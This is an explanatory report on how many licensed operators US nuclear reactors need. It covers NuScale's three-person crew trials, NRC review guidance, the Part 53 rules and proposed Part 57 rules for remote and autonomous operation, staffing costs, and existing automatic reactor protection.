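Licensed operators alone would cost a single small reactor with a conventional crew about $11 per megawatt-hour, a serious handicap when wholesale electricity often sells for a few tens of dollars. Running many modules from one control room removes most of that cost. Going from six operators to three saves another 70 cents per megawatt-hour, which helps but is unlikely to decide whether anyone builds the plant.

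The physics behind the industry's case is strong, but crew size also depends on how people divide up the work. When the NRC studied shift staffing at existing plants, crews at plants from similar suppliers made very different decisions as they walked through scenarios. The plants typically had more staff than their licences required, but were looking for savings that could shrink that margin. The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*, the 2005 manual for its reviewers, raises a further concern about plants like NuScale's, where an operator responsible for several reactors has to keep track of all of them and may face trouble on more than one at a time.

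### What the NRC asks for

The manual, NUREG-1791, divides the review into eleven steps. Suppose a company wants three people to run four small reactors from one room. It first names the exact rules it wants to depart from, describes the control room, and states how long the equipment takes to respond. If the plan also conflicts with rules the company has not mentioned, the reviewer pauses the review until the company completes its request.

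Next, the company must write a "concept of operations" describing who is on shift, which reactors each person controls, and how they interact with automated systems. This includes who monitors the automation, who can override it, and how control passes from software to a person.

The company then picks the conditions that would be hardest for this crew and explains why it left others out. Under the manual, it should consider start-ups, failed instruments, accidents worse than the plant is designed for, fatigue and the time of day. It must also look for lessons from similar plants or, if there are none, from other industries such as chemical manufacturing. NuScale had to look outside the nuclear industry because small modular reactors had so little operating history, according to the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its design review.

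In the fifth step, the company decides whether a person, a machine or both will perform each function, such as removing heat after a shutdown, and gives its reasons. If a person's action affects the risk of an accident, the company must say what happens if the person does it late, does only part of it or forgets.

Task analysis breaks each function into tasks. To restore cooling, an operator might have to notice an alarm, confirm it on a second display, open a valve and check that water is flowing. The company estimates how long each task takes and how long the operator has to do it. It also rates the demands on her eyes, ears, hands and attention, and checks whether tasks overlap. If she needs four minutes to restore cooling on one reactor but must start a pump on another within two minutes, the company has to add another person or more automation to the plan.

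The company groups the tasks into jobs, and the reviewer looks for conflicting duties. For example, a supervisor who has to keep an overview of the plant shouldn't also have to answer outside calls during an emergency. The staffing plan is based on these jobs and gives the number of people on each shift, their schedules, who can stand in for whom, and how long anyone called from elsewhere would take to arrive. The reviewer can then ask for extra evidence, such as estimates of how often people make particular errors.

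The NRC considers validation the most important step because it tests whether the crew can do in practice what the analysis predicts. The evidence may come from operating experience, computer models of human performance, or real people in a simulator. The company has to set pass criteria, and the manual gives examples such as starting a task within 60 seconds of an event or completing every action. The crew must also keep good "situation awareness", which means knowing what has happened, what state the plant is in and what is about to happen. Its workload must be neither too high nor too low.

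The NRC can approve the request only if it concludes that the smaller crew gives at least as much assurance of public safety as the existing rules do.

### Six operators for twelve reactors

In September 2015 NuScale told the NRC that it wanted six licensed operators to run up to twelve modules. The crew would have a shift manager, a control-room supervisor and a shift technical advisor, all with senior licences, and three reactor operators.

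NuScale tested the plan in August 2016 in a simulator of the twelve-module control room. Two crews each worked through three scenarios. All the crew members had operated a nuclear plant before and had some experience with NuScale's design.

In one scenario, several safety equipment failures forced the crew to add water to a module's containment vessel (the steel shell around the reactor) to prevent core damage. In the worst case NuScale had analysed, operators have about 90 minutes to do this. A second scenario disrupted several modules at once. In the third, much of the automation failed. NuScale's engineers doubted that such a widespread failure could happen, but including it made the test harder.

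Both crews completed the required tasks in time. The tests showed that some displays and procedures could be improved, but NuScale considered none of these issues a nuclear safety concern. The NRC accepted the six-person crew in its review of the design.

### Then three

NuScale concluded from the results that it could try a smaller crew. In May 2019 it ran the trials again with three people. One combined the jobs of shift manager and control-room supervisor, and the other two were at the controls.

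The participants came from crews that had tested the complete control room after the first trials. They had already received 260 hours of classroom teaching and 120 hours in the simulator, and NuScale gave them another four hours of lessons and 30 of simulator practice. NuScale told the NRC that it chose them for their availability and location, without considering their earlier performance.

By then the 2016 scenarios had circulated inside the company, so NuScale wrote new ones. Only three of the twenty events in them had also appeared in the participants' practice sessions. Two crews again ran three scenarios each:

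- One module leaked coolant and its fuel began to fail. The designers had arranged that nothing the crew did would save it.
- One module suffered a serious accident from the plant's analysis of shutdown risks, while other events on a second module added work.
- An event affected all the modules, and the crew had to shut them down by hand, with many steps but no time pressure.

Observers timed the tasks and watched the crews. At set points, participants answered questions about the state of the plant and rated their workload from 0 to 100 on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers things such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

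The crews completed every task except an administrative one with no deadline, which they put aside to deal with a fault. Situation awareness scores ranged from 90 to 100 percent and averaged 97. The average workload was 21 for the first operator, 18 for the supervisor and 13 for the second operator. The highest single rating was 80 for frustration, from a supervisor in the scenario in which the crew could not succeed.

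NRC staff watched recordings of every run. They asked whether the test had been too easy, because all three operators had started each scenario in the control room, although the plan lets one of them be anywhere on the site. NuScale replied that the two operators still in the control room could begin stabilising the plant, and that emergency paperwork could wait for the third. The staff agreed, because the safety analysis relies on operators for only two actions, both in very unlikely accidents, and one person can perform either from the control room.

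That reasoning is sound for the accidents NuScale analysed, but a run with the third operator outside the room would have been easy to add and would have tested the plan as written.

### Dropping the shift technical advisor

The three-person crew has no shift technical advisor. Every operating US reactor had one on shift in 2021, and the post requires a technical degree or a professional engineer's licence. NuScale's plan does not require anyone on shift to have either.

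NuScale had identified 32 tasks for the advisor. After removing duplicates and tasks that the design no longer needed, and splitting some of the others, it had 27. Seventeen were oversight tasks that the supervisor already shared, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were routine notifications. NuScale gave all 27 to the supervisor or shift manager and made the second senior operator available to check and advise.

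The control room's software also does much of what an advisor does elsewhere. At most plants, the advisor moves between instruments to check a few critical safety functions, such as core cooling. NuScale's displays show these functions continuously for every module, raise an alarm when one is in danger, and link to the procedure for restoring it. The NRC staff accepted these displays, together with better operator training and the time available to phone an engineer, as an alternative to a dedicated advisor.

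The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, independent experts who advise the NRC's commissioners, agreed that three operators were enough. But in *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter to the agency's senior staff official, the committee called the plan a major departure from decades of practice that could set a strong precedent. It recommended adding an independent engineer to the crew during the first plant's startup, until operators have experience with several modules. It also warned that crews could come to trust the computer displays too much, and wanted them to practise with confusing partial failures as well as complete ones.

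One committee member, Dennis Bley, wrote separately about the value of an independent observer. In the nuclear navy, he had noticed that senior officers who were only watching often gave the hint that ended a worsening event. When they took over the controls themselves, things often went wrong. In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, Bley argued that adding a second senior operator solves the workload and education problems but not groupthink, because that operator is part of the crew whose thinking needs checking.

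Bley still supported the approval for NuScale because its design lets operators shut down a confusing module with a simple action, leave it to cool passively, and concentrate on the others. He did not want the NRC to assume that other plants could also do without an independent advisor.

### The conditions of approval

The NRC's decision did not give any plant a smaller crew. It approved a technical argument that a future plant can use when it requests an exemption, and the NRC staff told the committee in June 2021 that they would check the conditions then. A plant must meet all of these:

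- Its safety analysis relies on no operator action in the accidents it is designed to withstand.
- Only two human actions are important in more extreme accidents. Both are easy to recognise, and one licensed operator can perform either from the control room.
- The displays keep the features that the crews used in the trials, including continuous monitoring of safety functions, ranked alarms and links to procedures.
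- Operators learn the relevant physics and engineering, how to limit core damage, and the details of their own plant.

A company applying to run such a plant must also evaluate any change to the assumptions behind NuScale's trials. The trials assumed that the three operators do not direct refuelling or serve in the fire brigade, that an unlicensed colleague handles calls to outside agencies in an emergency, and that a separate centre helps to manage maintenance work. A plant that gave these jobs to its operators could not rely on the trial results alone.

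The approved minimum is two senior operators and one reactor operator on site. While any module contains fuel, two of these operators must be in the control room, including a senior operator. Moving fuel requires an extra senior operator, as it does at existing plants.

The proposed rule certifying the original design included its own staffing requirements, based on the six-person crew, so an owner who used that rule would need an exemption to run the plant with three operators. The simulator modelled twelve 50-megawatt modules, but the design the NRC approved in 2025 has six 77-megawatt modules. Fewer modules should mean less work, but higher power could change how accidents unfold, so an applicant has to show that the conditions still hold. Nobody has built a NuScale plant, so the three-person crew has never run a real one.

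### The Halden experiments

The NRC helped fund research on crew size long before NuScale applied. *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors* (Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau, 2000) reported an experiment by the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. The experiment compared a conventional plant, represented by a simulator of the Loviisa plant in Finland, with an advanced plant, which Halden's laboratory represented by simulating Loviisa with passive safety systems added.

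The researchers tested two crew sizes in each plant. The normal crew had four people, reflecting the US staffing rule. The minimum crew was smaller, and its size differed between the plants, according to *Effects of advanced plant design features and control room staffing*, a conference paper on the experiment. The experiment can show how a particular crew copes with a particular plant. It is less able to separate the effect of passive safety from the effect of a smaller crew, because the minimum crews differed in size.

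The advisor's location seemed to significantly affect whether he noticed problems in what the operators were doing, according to Bley. This finding came up again in the argument over NuScale. Halden followed it up with an experiment, published in December 2020, that put the advisor at the supervisor's desk, at an adjacent desk with separate displays, or in another room with displays.

The researchers observed groupthink in both arrangements where the advisor sat in the control room, but not when the advisor was in another room. Supervisors tended to use a nearby advisor as an extra operator. The crews preferred this, but it made the advisor less independent.

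NRC staff gave the result little weight because the groupthink had caused no harm in the experiment. Bley replied that this was luck. He compared the staff's reasoning to that before the *Challenger* disaster, when engineers and managers took partly eroded seals on earlier shuttle flights as evidence that a safety margin remained. His objection is persuasive, because an experiment with a few crews can reveal a weakness without producing the accident it might one day cause.

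### What the 2026 guidance changes

The NRC's interim guidance of March 2026 adapts the 2005 manual to staffing plans under Part 53. Companies propose their own minimum crews under that rule, so they need no exemption from the table. Reviewers still follow the eleven steps, but several of the steps have changed.

The final question for reviewers is now whether the plan provides "reasonable assurance that plant safety functions can be maintained", rather than whether it is as safe as the old rules would make it. This suits designs for which the old table makes little sense. But without a fixed point of comparison, the decision depends more on the quality of the company's analysis and on the reviewer's judgement. Reviewers must also check that the minimum crew is binding on the company, for example through the plant's technical specifications.

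Companies should now examine the full range of conditions that their staff will have to manage, whereas under the 2005 manual they could concentrate on the most difficult. They should also describe how the crew will handle refuelling and changes in output to follow demand. Task analysis is now lighter, because companies need to set out performance requirements only for key tasks.

The largest change is that the guidance replaces the shift technical advisor with engineering expertise that operators can call on in all plant conditions, for situations that their training and procedures don't cover. The engineer can be a member of the crew, work elsewhere on the site, or work off site. She must know the current state of the plant, and if she is off site she needs much the same data as the operators. Two communication links must connect her to the crew, and they must be different enough that one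 event is unlikely to disable both. She advises the crew but does not give orders, unless she also holds an operating post that lets her.

One engineer may serve several plants of similar design if the company shows that she can handle the work. The NRC has previously accepted a response time of up to ten minutes, which seems reasonable for a reactor that can stay safe for days without operator action. But at Three Mile Island, the crew made its worst mistake within about five minutes, so an engineer who took ten minutes to respond would have arrived too late to prevent it.

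An engineer in another building may also be more independent than one in the control room, if Halden's result holds outside the laboratory. But in the 2020 experiment the advisor watched the event as it happened, while an engineer on call may not hear about a problem until the crew realises it needs help. To get the benefit Halden found, a company would have to assign the engineer to monitor events as well as answer calls.

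### Rare events and quiet nights

NuScale's three-person crews succeeded in all six runs, but six runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate. If such crews failed one run in four, they would still pass six independent runs about 18 percent of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than six independent runs would provide, because the same two crews did all of them. However, observers could also see how much time the crews had to spare, which makes the evidence stronger than the pass count alone.

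A simulator can also reproduce only the failures that somebody thought to program. Bley points out that real events tend to combine several faults with misleading instruments and old, unnoticed defects. He cites a 2010 fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, where seven existing problems affected how the fire developed or what the operators believed. The crew did not recognise that the reactor was cooling too fast, and operators said this was partly because the event resembled one they had practised in the simulator.

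The strongest part of NuScale's case for a smaller crew is the reactor's design, and the simulator trials are supporting evidence. If a module stays safe for three days without help, a crew that misreads an unexpected event has time to discover the mistake. A plant whose operators must act within minutes could produce equally good simulator results but would deserve much less confidence.

Long quiet shifts are harder to test. NuScale made the trials as busy as it could, and the second operator still rated the workload at 13 out of 100 on average. These ratings are subjective, and NuScale used them mainly to spot increases in workload. The NRC's staff took the low scores as support for the plan. But the 2005 manual also warns against too little work, and a night with twelve modules running normally would presumably involve less work than an emergency.

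A smaller crew could make operators more or less alert. Each person would have more to watch, which may help a little, but fewer colleagues would be there to notice when someone stops watching. With one of the three elsewhere on the site, only two people would be in the control room, and if one fell asleep, only the other could wake him.

Participants in a trial also know that something is about to go wrong. A company could get closer to real conditions by keeping a crew in the simulator for a full twelve-hour night, letting nothing happen for the first ten hours, and then freezing one display without an alarm. Reviewers have grounds to ask for such a test, because the 2005 manual lists fatigue and time of day among the conditions to analyse. The test would be slow and expensive, and the crew would still know they were in a simulator.

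## Can a reactor run without individually licensed operators, or from another site?

A US reactor can legally run without individually licensed operators if the company shows that nobody has to act to keep the public safe in an accident. Part 53, the NRC's rules for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026 and gives the staff of plants that meet this condition a general licence. It does not require anyone to be at the controls, so an operator could work from another site. Part 57, which the NRC proposed on 1 May 2026, would expressly allow remote and autonomous operation of very small reactors. No commercial reactor runs under either set of rules yet.

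### Which plants qualify?

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would suit any reactor technology. The agency finished those rules, known as Part 53, more than a year before its end-of-2027 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Part 53 is optional, and developers can still apply under Parts 50 and 52, which evolved around large water-cooled reactors, as Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains. Those who do must also follow the staffing table.

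eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026) defines two classes of plant under Part 53. A self-reliant-mitigation facility (self-reliant plant) meets five criteria that together rule out dependence on people in an accident. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility (interaction-dependent plant). The NRC decides each plant's class when it approves the operating licence.

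The NRC (2026) described what the criteria demand when it replied to public comments on the rule:

- In the accidents that the plant must be designed to withstand, radiation doses stay within the limits without human action.
- The plant also copes with the other events in its safety analysis without relying on people.
- Its protection comes from features that work by their nature, such as heat escaping through the reactor vessel, or from equipment that engineers have protected against human failures.
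- It has adequate layers of protection even if nobody takes any important action.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, wanted the test to have a time limit. It suggested seven days without operator action in one comment and 72 hours in another, and warned that few plants would pass an open-ended test. The NRC refused, because a plant must reach a defined end state without relying on people, however long that takes. The refusal seems right, since a reactor that needs somebody to refill a tank on the fourth day still depends on people, even if they have plenty of time. NuScale's plant could well be interaction-dependent by this standard, because its safety analysis includes two important human actions in extreme accidents.

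The NRC did soften the test in another way. One commenter read the draft as requiring every layer of protection to work without people, which would be very hard to achieve. The final rule lets operators provide extra layers, as long as the plant does not need them.

Another commenter, Tom Gurdziel, asked the NRC to add digital software and controls to the accepted kinds of protection. The NRC declined, saying that it wanted highly robust mechanisms against human error. Elsewhere in the same replies, it told a commenter that an applicant could meet the criteria through automation. The two answers are compatible if automation can count, but the applicant must show that it is robust, as with any other protection.

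The amount of automation does not decide the class. A highly automated plant is interaction-dependent if somebody must step in when the software fails, while a plant with simple manual controls could be self-reliant if it cools itself. The company must also ensure that the design continues to meet the criteria, according to CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* (2026).

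### How a general licence works

Part 53 grants a licence to anyone who meets its conditions for a generally licensed reactor operator, so these operators don't apply to the NRC or receive a licence from it. They have to pass their employer's examination and hold a job that may involve moving the controls.

Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor developer, wanted the NRC to accept companies' own certification of their operators. The NRC replied that the Atomic Energy Act requires it to set uniform conditions for licensing operators. A general licence formally meets that requirement, though the company does nearly all the work.

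The company analyses the operator's job, designs the training, and writes, runs and marks the examination. The NRC approves the programme when it licenses the plant, but it doesn't have to approve each examination, and no federal examiner tests the candidate. The company also proposes how often to retest its operators. These operators can keep up their skills in a simulator, whereas individually licensed operators have to spend time on shift.

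Generally licensed operators may move the controls and direct one another, so the NRC treats them as equivalent to senior operators. According to CustomsMobile, they must be able to:

- judge whether equipment is fit for service and follow the plant's operating limits
- manage maintenance and keep radioactive releases within limits
- interpret reactor data and assess an emergency
- shut down the reactor
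- send out and direct operations and maintenance staff
- carry out the emergency plan and notify the authorities

They can also approve a departure from the plant's licence in an emergency, according to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026). This power is hard to reconcile with the NRC's view that these operators have no part in keeping the plant safe. In its Part 57 proposal, which gives similar operators the same power, the NRC argues that the power exists for situations nobody has foreseen, so somebody must have it even at a plant that should never need it. I agree, but that is also a reason to test these operators' judgement more independently than Part 53 does.

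The NRC can still inspect the training and suspend the general licence of an individual who breaks the rules. The company must report the names of its operators every year. The operators remain subject to fitness-for-duty rules but need no medical examination.

New York State objected to this arrangement and wanted these operators to hold licences and meet medical standards similar to those for other reactor operators. The NRC answered that the operators would have minimal effect on safety because the design had removed the need for them to act.

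That answer depends on the safety analysis being right. If the analysis missed a way for the reactor to overheat, the plant would need help from an operator who hadn't been trained for that event. The chance is probably small for a very small reactor that loses heat easily. But Part 53 has no size limit, so I'd want the NRC to be stricter with a large self-reliant plant.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, complained that the proposed rule would do little to reduce paperwork, and another commenter considered the simulator requirements excessive. The NRC kept those requirements and cited its estimate that the proposed rule would save about $2 million for each plant that used generally licensed operators.

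### Individual licences under Part 53

Interaction-dependent plants still need individually licensed operators and senior operators. But Part 53 lets the company run and grade the whole initial examination, including the practical part that NRC examiners conduct under Part 55. The NRC approves each examination in advance and can attend. The company also proposes how many significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity candidates must complete, based on its design, which replaces the fixed minimum of five.

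Annie Caputo, then an NRC commissioner, had proposed edits that would have kept most of Part 55 for these operators. A commenter supported her edits, partly because companies with existing plants could keep using one programme. The NRC said this would lose the savings from the new approach, and that companies can still choose to use their Part 55 programmes at a Part 53 plant.

One commenter objected that an operator's six-year licence could expire before a microreactor needed new fuel. The NRC kept the six-year term because renewal lets it check the operator's health and performance, which do not depend on when the reactor is refuelled.

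### What replaced the staffing table

Each company writes its own staffing plan. At an interaction-dependent plant, it must state how many operators and senior operators it will have in every mode of operation, and support those numbers with an analysis of the work. At a self-reliant plant, it must explain how its operators will continually monitor every fuelled reactor and how someone will be responsible for the plant at all times, according to eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026).

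Under the second part of that duty, an operator can't go off duty until somebody takes over from her, even if the reactor has run smoothly for months. But the rule doesn't specify how many reactors she may watch or how often she must check each one.

The NRC approves the plan, and the company must then follow it. The plan also covers jobs such as maintenance, firefighting and security. A draft of the rule set minimum numbers for some of these staff, but the NRC removed them after the Nuclear Energy Institute objected. A company must still explain who will fight fires, but it doesn't have to commit to a number of firefighters.

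New York State warned that plant-specific plans would make it harder for states and the public to know what a plant must do, or to petition the NRC for enforcement. The NRC replied that the plans will be public and similarly organised. That helps, but a state official will have to find and understand a different plan for each plant, whereas the old table fits on one page.

Hybrid Power Technologies also wanted one manager on every shift, present in person, with authority over all operations. The NRC considered this too restrictive for the variety of plants it expects.

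Some lessons from Three Mile Island still apply to every plant. Where a relief valve matters to a safety barrier, the displays must show directly whether the valve is open or closed, which the panel light did not do in 1979.

The shift technical advisor is no longer a separate post. Operators instead consult an engineer, who must know the plant and hold either a professional engineer's licence or a bachelor's degree in engineering, engineering technology or physical science.

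The Nuclear Energy Institute argued against the degree requirement, saying that training reforms after Three Mile Island gave operators a better foundation. The NRC kept the requirement, citing a 1989 policy statement that said some people on each shift needed a deep understanding of engineering. That policy is good support for requiring a degree but weaker support for the rest of the new arrangement, because it called for that knowledge on the shift itself, while Part 53 allows it to be available by phone.

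### Operating from another site under Part 53

Part 53 permits remote operation mainly by leaving out the old rule on where operators must be. The draft rule required that generally licensed operators be able to shut down the reactor from their location, but it did not require this for individually licensed operators. A commenter pointed out that individually licensed operators could also be off site. The NRC agreed, and the final rule requires plants with either type of operator to give them an immediate way to shut down the reactor from wherever they are.

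A remote operator needs a working communications link to do that, and the shutdown requirement doesn't specify what should happen if the link fails. A company could make the reactor shut itself down whenever it loses contact. That would be the cautious choice for the reactor, but for an Arctic town that relies on it for heat, an unnecessary shutdown in January could be more dangerous than letting it run.

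The Nuclear Energy Institute asked for a way to operate several distant plants from one control centre, with operators licensed for a specific reactor design as well as for a location. In 2025, Oklo, a Californian developer, made a similar proposal to the NRC to let people who had qualified on its Aurora design work at any Aurora plant.

The NRC accepted much of this. It said an operator may hold a licence for comparable reactors at different sites if one company holds the reactor licences for all of them, and it reworded the rule to make this clearer. But it would not license people for a design in general, because companies may run the same reactor with different procedures, training and management. An operator in Idaho could therefore control her employer's reactors in ten states, but she couldn't take the licence to another company.

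Another commenter imagined an unlicensed person choosing between operating modes, with the reactor's own systems carrying out the change. For example, a factory manager might select "half power" at the weekend. The NRC said this might be allowed if the manager did not operate anything that legally counts as a control, and if a licensed operator monitored the plant whenever the choice could affect its power.

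Part 53 loosens the rules further for load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output to match demand. The existing rules do not permit this in response to outside signals. Part 53 allows it if a licensed operator, an automated control system, or a protection system set to act earlier than usual can immediately reject an unsafe demand. According to eCFR, the rule that a licensed person must monitor any equipment affecting the reactor's power does not apply during load following.

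A grid company's computer could therefore send a request for more power at 3 a.m., and the reactor could supply it without anyone approving the change. At a self-reliant plant, someone would still have to be monitoring the reactor, but they could let the automation handle the request and step in only if something looked wrong.

### Part 57 and microreactors

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, directing the NRC to review all its regulations. The order also called for a way to license microreactors and modular reactors in large numbers, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The agency announced Part 57 in April 2026.

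A microreactor produces about 20 megawatts of electricity or less, and no commercial one was operating worldwide in mid-2026, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules*. Part 57 would also cover other reactors with similarly low risks. A reactor would qualify only if an accident could not expose anyone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan, and if it contained no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium. The NRC hopes to issue operating licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

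Like Part 53, the proposal divides plants by whether they depend on operators, but its test is simpler. A plant would be "operator-independent" if it stays within the 1 rem limit without operator action, and its operators would hold general licences. A plant that needs operator action to stay within the limit would be "operator-dependent" and would need individually licensed operators.

General licences would come with fewer checks than under Part 53. The NRC would approve the company's examination programme but not its training programme, although it could inspect both. Under the approved programme, the company could excuse experienced people from some or all of the examination. It would not need a full simulator and could use the reactor itself for training. A general licence would last as long as the holder's job might require her to move the controls, even if she almost never did.

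The staffing plan would be part of the plant's licence, so the company would need a licence amendment to change it. The operator would still need to be able to immediately shut down the reactor by hand. The NRC says a licensed person would oversee the facility, but its discussion of operators does not include Part 53's explicit duty of continual monitoring.

### What the proposal says about remote crews

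The NRC calls remote and autonomous operation a "paradigm shift" for the industry and for itself. Its proposal would allow both, but the agency also asks the public whether it should allow them and what extra requirements would be needed. This suggests that the NRC had not settled the question when it published the draft.

Current fitness-for-duty rules limit working hours for operators who direct work on site, but not for people who do so from elsewhere. Part 57 would apply the limits to people at a remote control station who operate equipment important to safety, or direct others who do. It would also let a supervisor assess a tired worker by video if a trained person was in the room with the worker.

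Small crews create other problems. People who work closely together may be reluctant to report a colleague, and a team of four can easily guess when the next random drug test is due. The NRC suggests that outsiders observe such crews by video. This seems especially worthwhile after Peach Bottom, where supervisors slept on duty along with the crew. Companies that could not keep drug tests unpredictable would have to pool their workers with other companies' workers for testing, and could collect saliva samples over a video call.

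The proposal also includes rules for sites with no staff present. Some microreactors will use more highly enriched uranium than today's plants do. If a site with one of these reactors had no staff, the company would have to check its nuclear material at least every six months, twice as often as the ordinary rules require.

One NRC provision on fitness-for-duty programmes looks too loose. A company could design its own programme if the reactor needs no operator action to stay within the dose limit, or if no credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could push it over the limit. Because the NRC's wording requires only one of these conditions, a reactor might qualify by cooling itself without operator action, yet still be vulnerable to a mistake during maintenance. Requiring both conditions would close this gap.

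### Developers, critics and the missing final rule

Several developers have based their business plans on small or off-site crews. Westinghouse says its five-megawatt eVinci can operate autonomously, and Radiant plans to monitor its one-megawatt Kaleidos reactors remotely. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, praised Part 57 as ambitious.

The Maryland Attorney General's Office opposed a different part of the plan, known as generic finality. Under this rule, once the NRC had approved a design, opponents could not reopen settled issues when a company applied to build the same reactor elsewhere. Maryland argued that this would weaken states' ability to protect their residents, because states would get too little notice of reactors spread across the country.

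The objection also matters for staffing. Beveridge & Diamond notes that generic finality could extend to some operational matters, and that companies could standardise their plans for staffing and remote operation. If the NRC gave finality to a remote-operation plan, people living near a later reactor that used the plan might be unable to challenge it, even if the communications links in their area were poor. Members of the public also asked the NRC how they could see an applicant's evidence that it meets the 1 rem limit.

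The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had pressed the NRC over NuScale's missing advisor, now has a narrower role and less room to take up a question like remote staffing on its own initiative. Its work in April 2026 focused on functions required by statute, as Executive Order 14300 directs, according to ACRS's *Summary Report and Certified Minutes* (2026). NRC staff still briefed the full committee on Part 57 on 6 May, using the slides *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026).

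The executive order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish its new rules. Part 57 was not final by 22 October, when the agency announced its first major reactor rule under the order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Part 57 apparently was still not final by early December, so its provisions on remote operation could change.

### Which human duties remain?

The table compares the main duties. It leaves out Part 57's operator-dependent plants, which would use individually licensed operators instead of generally licensed ones.

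| Duty | Existing rules | Part 53, interaction-dependent | Part 53, self-reliant | Part 57 proposal, operator-independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a licence to move the controls | Individual | Individual | General | General |
| Be at the controls | Whenever the reactor operates | No | No | No |
| Monitor the reactor | From the controls | As the staffing plan requires | Continually, from any suitable place | As the staffing plan requires |
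| Be able to shut it down at once | From the control room | From her location | From her location | Yes |
| Supervise changes to the core | Senior operator | Senior operator | Generally licensed operator | Generally licensed operator |
| Approve an emergency departure from the licence | Senior operator | Senior operator | Generally licensed operator | Generally licensed operator |

Under Parts 53 and 57, the duty to supervise changes to the core does not apply to a reactor that refuels while running.

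At a self-reliant plant, the operator's everyday duty is to watch a reactor that should never require her to act. Watching is the part of the job that people have done worst, as the sleeping crews at Peach Bottom and the bored operator in Arkansas showed. A lapse would matter much less at a self-reliant plant. But the company would be paying someone for work that is harder to do well than it looks, and the NRC would have few ways to find out whether she was doing it.

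### Ten reactors, one control centre

Suppose a company has ten five-megawatt reactors at ten sites. As before, each round-the-clock post takes 5.6 people, each costing $200,000 a year, and the reactors average 90 percent of full output. The table rounds up to whole people at each site.

| Arrangement | People in total | People per reactor | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four licensed people on shift at every site | 230 | 23 | $117 |
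| One licensed person on shift at every site | 60 | 6 | $30 |
| Three licensed people on shift at one remote centre | 17 | 1.7 | $9 |
| The same centre, plus one technician on shift at every site | 77 | 7.7 | $39 |

Staffing these reactors according to the existing table would make them far too expensive almost anywhere. Even one operator at each site would add $30 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, which is why developers care so much about remote operation.

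Three posts is an assumption, since neither Part 53 nor Part 57 sets a number. With a single post, the company would need six people, or 0.6 per reactor, but nobody could take over when the operator went to the toilet. Two posts would require 12 people and solve that problem. A third would allow one person to think about the whole situation while the other two deal with separate reactors.

Most of the saving disappears if each site also needs a technician day and night. A few travelling teams would be cheaper, but they might take hours to reach a fire or a stuck door at a remote site. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on what the reactor does in the meantime and whether local firefighters know how to respond.

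Problems at ten reactors are also unlikely to be completely independent. One storm could cut the links to several sites, and one faulty software update could affect them all. A company that wants to rely on three people should have to test them in a scenario where every reactor needs attention at once.

The NRC's economic analysis of Part 57 assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years. If each applicant ran one reactor and all the reactors operated at once, the existing staffing table would require about 51,000 licence holders. Remote centres with three people on shift for every ten reactors would need about 3,800, in the same range as the few thousand people who hold reactor operators' licences today.

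## What do machines and AI already do in these control rooms?

Machines take the fastest control actions in reactors and on the grid, and US rules require many of them. Most of these machines follow fixed instructions written by engineers. As of late 2026, AI in both industries mainly makes forecasts, searches documents, drafts text and looks for early signs of equipment trouble. No US company appears to let AI move the controls of a commercial reactor.

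### What a reactor does before anyone acts

Under the NRC's general design criteria, a list of basic engineering requirements for nuclear plants, a reactor must shut down automatically before its fuel exceeds set limits. Emergency equipment must also start automatically when sensors detect an accident.

Four separate channels typically measure the pressure in a pressurised-water reactor. If any two register pressure below the limit, circuit breakers cut the electricity to the devices that hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop in within two or three seconds. One faulty sensor can therefore neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. Backup diesel generators are ready to power the emergency pumps about ten seconds after receiving a signal to start.

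Once an automatic protective action starts, it must run to completion, and operators must take a deliberate step to return the equipment to normal. They can still override the automatic system after that, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when it reduced the flow of emergency water.

The control room must also have switches for starting these actions by hand. On 25 February 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey sent a shutdown signal, but the breakers stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down manually about half a minute later. The same breakers had failed three days earlier, but nobody noticed because the crew had pressed the manual switch at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. The NRC then required plants to add backup equipment that works independently of the protection system.

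Designers avoid relying on people in the first minutes because a crew needs time to work out what is wrong. Swain and Guttmann estimated in their 1983 handbook on human error, written for the NRC, that a crew will almost certainly not have diagnosed an abnormal event after one minute. They put the chance that the crew still has not diagnosed it at 10 percent after ten minutes, 1 percent after twenty and 0.1 percent after thirty. These figures rest largely on expert judgement, but they explain why US safety analyses have traditionally relied on no operator action for roughly the first ten minutes, and why many European ones rely on none for the first thirty.

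Automation also runs during normal operation. Many pressurised-water reactors have a system that, when switched on, compares the temperature of the cooling water with a target and moves the control rods to correct any difference. A person would need an NRC licence to do this.

### What the grid does before anyone acts

When a tree touches a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the surge of current and signals circuit breakers to disconnect the line. This usually happens within a tenth of a second, faster than a person could see the alarm.

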